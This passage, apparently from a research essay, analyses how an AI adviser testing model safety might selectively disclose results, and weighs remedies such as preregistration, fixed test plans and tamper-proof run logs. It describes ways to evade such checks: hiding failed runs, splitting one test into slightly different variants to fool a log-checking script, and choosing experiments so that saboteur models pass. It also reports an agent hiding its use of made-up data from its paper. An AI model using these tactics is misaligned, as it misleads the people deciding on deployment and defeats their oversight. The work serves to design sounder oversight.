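Dai and colleagues also find that if the decision-maker knows exactly how many extra experiments the adviser can run, the adviser gets its full persuasion payoff in every equilibrium. It can make all the extra experiments useless ones and show them to her, which proves that it has hidden nothing. A complete log would have much the same effect, and in the three-option example it would return the adviser's payoff to 1.8. The log would stop the adviser from deceiving her about how many experiments it ran, but it would also restore the commitment that made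 the adviser persuasive.

### When openness leads to less testing

An adviser may also run fewer tests if it must show all of them. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) compares open and hidden testing when the adviser and the decision-maker would agree if they knew the truth, but the decision-maker needs more convincing.

Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.6, and a test that is right 70% of the time can be run up to three times. The decision-maker deploys the model if her posterior probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, while the adviser favors deployment if that probability is at least 0.2. Three fails would lower the probability to 0.11, and both would want to hold the model back. Two fails would lower it to 0.22. The adviser would then still want to deploy, but the decision-maker would hold the model back whatever the third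 run showed.

If testing is open, the adviser runs no tests, and the decision-maker deploys every model and is right 60% of the time. If testing is hidden, the adviser runs all three tests. It tells her if all three fail, and otherwise shows her one pass. She knows that it may be hiding two fails, but she still learns when the evidence is bad enough to worry even the adviser. Her accuracy rises to 72%, and the adviser is better off too.

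Hidden testing can also help the decision-maker against an adviser that always wants deployment, though it leaves the adviser worse off. Suppose the prior is the usual 0.3 and the adviser can run a test twice that is right 75% of the time. When testing is open, the adviser stops after a first pass because that is enough to persuade her. When testing is hidden, one pass no longer persuades her because she suspects a hidden fail, so the adviser has to produce two.

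| Adviser | Open, and it may stop when it likes | Hidden, and it may show what it likes | All runs required and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly aligned (prior 0.6, up to three runs) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Always wants deployment (prior 0.3, up to two runs) | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The last column, which is not part of Herresthal's comparison, suggests a remedy. Openness did harm only because the adviser could avoid testing. If the decision-maker fixes the number of runs and sees every result, she does at least as well as under secrecy in both examples, and she doesn't have to guess what the adviser left out.

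Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, go further and find that the decision-maker never does worse when the adviser gathers evidence covertly. Their adviser pays for evidence, pays again to have a third party certify a result, and wants the decision-maker's estimate to be as high as possible. An AI adviser whose training rewarded high safety ratings would be similar.

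Suppose the decision-maker initially thinks a model has a 0.3 probability of being safe. If she can see whether the adviser tests, any test leaves her average estimate at 0.3, so the adviser gains nothing by paying for one. It runs no tests, and she learns nothing. Now suppose she can't see whether it tests, and takes silence as a sign that the adviser knows nothing. A secret perfect test would then raise her estimate to 1 for safe models and leave it at 0.3 for unsafe ones, for an average of 0.51. If the test and the certificate cost less than the adviser gains from this increase, it will run the test. She realizes this, so she treats silence as bad news and learns something from it. The adviser was better off when she could see whether it tested, because it could then commit to staying ignorant.

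However, this is a weak argument for secrecy in AI testing. An AI adviser can show a result at almost no cost, and in the same model, an adviser that can certify results for free gathers no evidence even in private, because it can prove that it has learned nothing. Here too, the adviser in the open case is free not to test.

### What happened when researchers had to register

As a partial remedy, researchers in medicine and psychology have tried registering their plans before they collect data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had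 registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Registration makes researchers name their main outcome in advance, so they can't measure many things and then present the best result as the trial's main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

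But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some alternative explanations. For example, 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. They concede that ordinary care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

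Part of the fall may also reflect a better choice of experiment, which registration does not guarantee. In their list of trials, 10 of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width. In 21 of the 25 later trials, the main outcome was death, a heart attack or another clinical event, which is harder to improve.

Psychology has a stricter version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Registered reports include many attempts to repeat earlier studies, but excluding them raises the figure only to 50%, according to the study's preprint. The gap is large, but researchers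 who choose this format may also test riskier ideas, and the study did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

Ordinary registration, in which the journal still decides after seeing the results, looks much less effective. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the others, though the registered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants versus 116). Researchers choose whether to register, so this comparison can't establish cause either, but it is a reason not to rely on a registry alone.

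A registry also needs someone to enforce it. Dai and colleagues cite a review of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration within a year. Only about 41% met that deadline.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for registering studies of AI behavior because in these studies, too, researchers can stop when the result looks good, switch outcomes or report selectively. The psychology results suggest that an AI developer should copy the registered report format. Before the adviser runs anything, the decision-maker would approve the test plan, including the number of runs, and state what she will do after each possible result.

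### What a log of every run would add

A developer has an advantage over a drug regulator because the AI adviser runs its experiments on the developer's own computers. Software that the adviser can't alter could record every run, including those outside the registered plan.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help an AI auditor find faults, such as selective reporting, in the work of automated research systems. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The logs also contained things that the papers left out. In one project, Agent Laboratory tested its method on made-up data and gave speed as the reason in its log, but did not mention the made-up data in its paper.

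In the example with the 20% test, a log of five runs would raise accuracy from 0.53 to almost 1.00, and a short script could check the log by listing every result for each model. But the adviser could instead write five slightly different tests and run each once. The script would then find no repeats, and someone would have to judge whether the five were really one experiment.

If an adviser makes 2,000 runs and a person needs three minutes to check each, reading the log takes 100 hours, or about twelve and a half working days. That would lengthen the 19-day project described earlier to more than 31 days. An AI reader would be faster, but Luo and colleagues' auditor was still wrong about one time in four.

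The decision-maker may not need to check everything with equal care. In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. They disagreed about as much as human teams do, mostly because they differed on a few choices of method. Agents that made the same choices got similar results. A decision-maker who knew which choices mattered could check those first. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data, and reporting results across the whole range of reasonable analyses. The decision-maker should also know if someone asked the adviser for a compelling result.

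Even reading the log carefully can't correct a biased initial choice of experiments. If the adviser runs only the conversation test and reports every result, the log is complete and contains nothing suspicious, but the saboteurs still pass. The log also omits experiments that the adviser decided not to run because it could predict their results. As advisers get better at such predictions, they will have less need to hide runs, so a clean log will be weaker evidence that they were even-handed.

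Logging everything might also discourage a partly aligned adviser from exploring, as in Herresthal's example. A developer could let the adviser explore without counting those results for or against a model, then base the decision on fresh runs that the decision-maker specified in advance. An unsafe model that passed the 20% test by luck during exploration has only a 20% chance of passing a fresh run.
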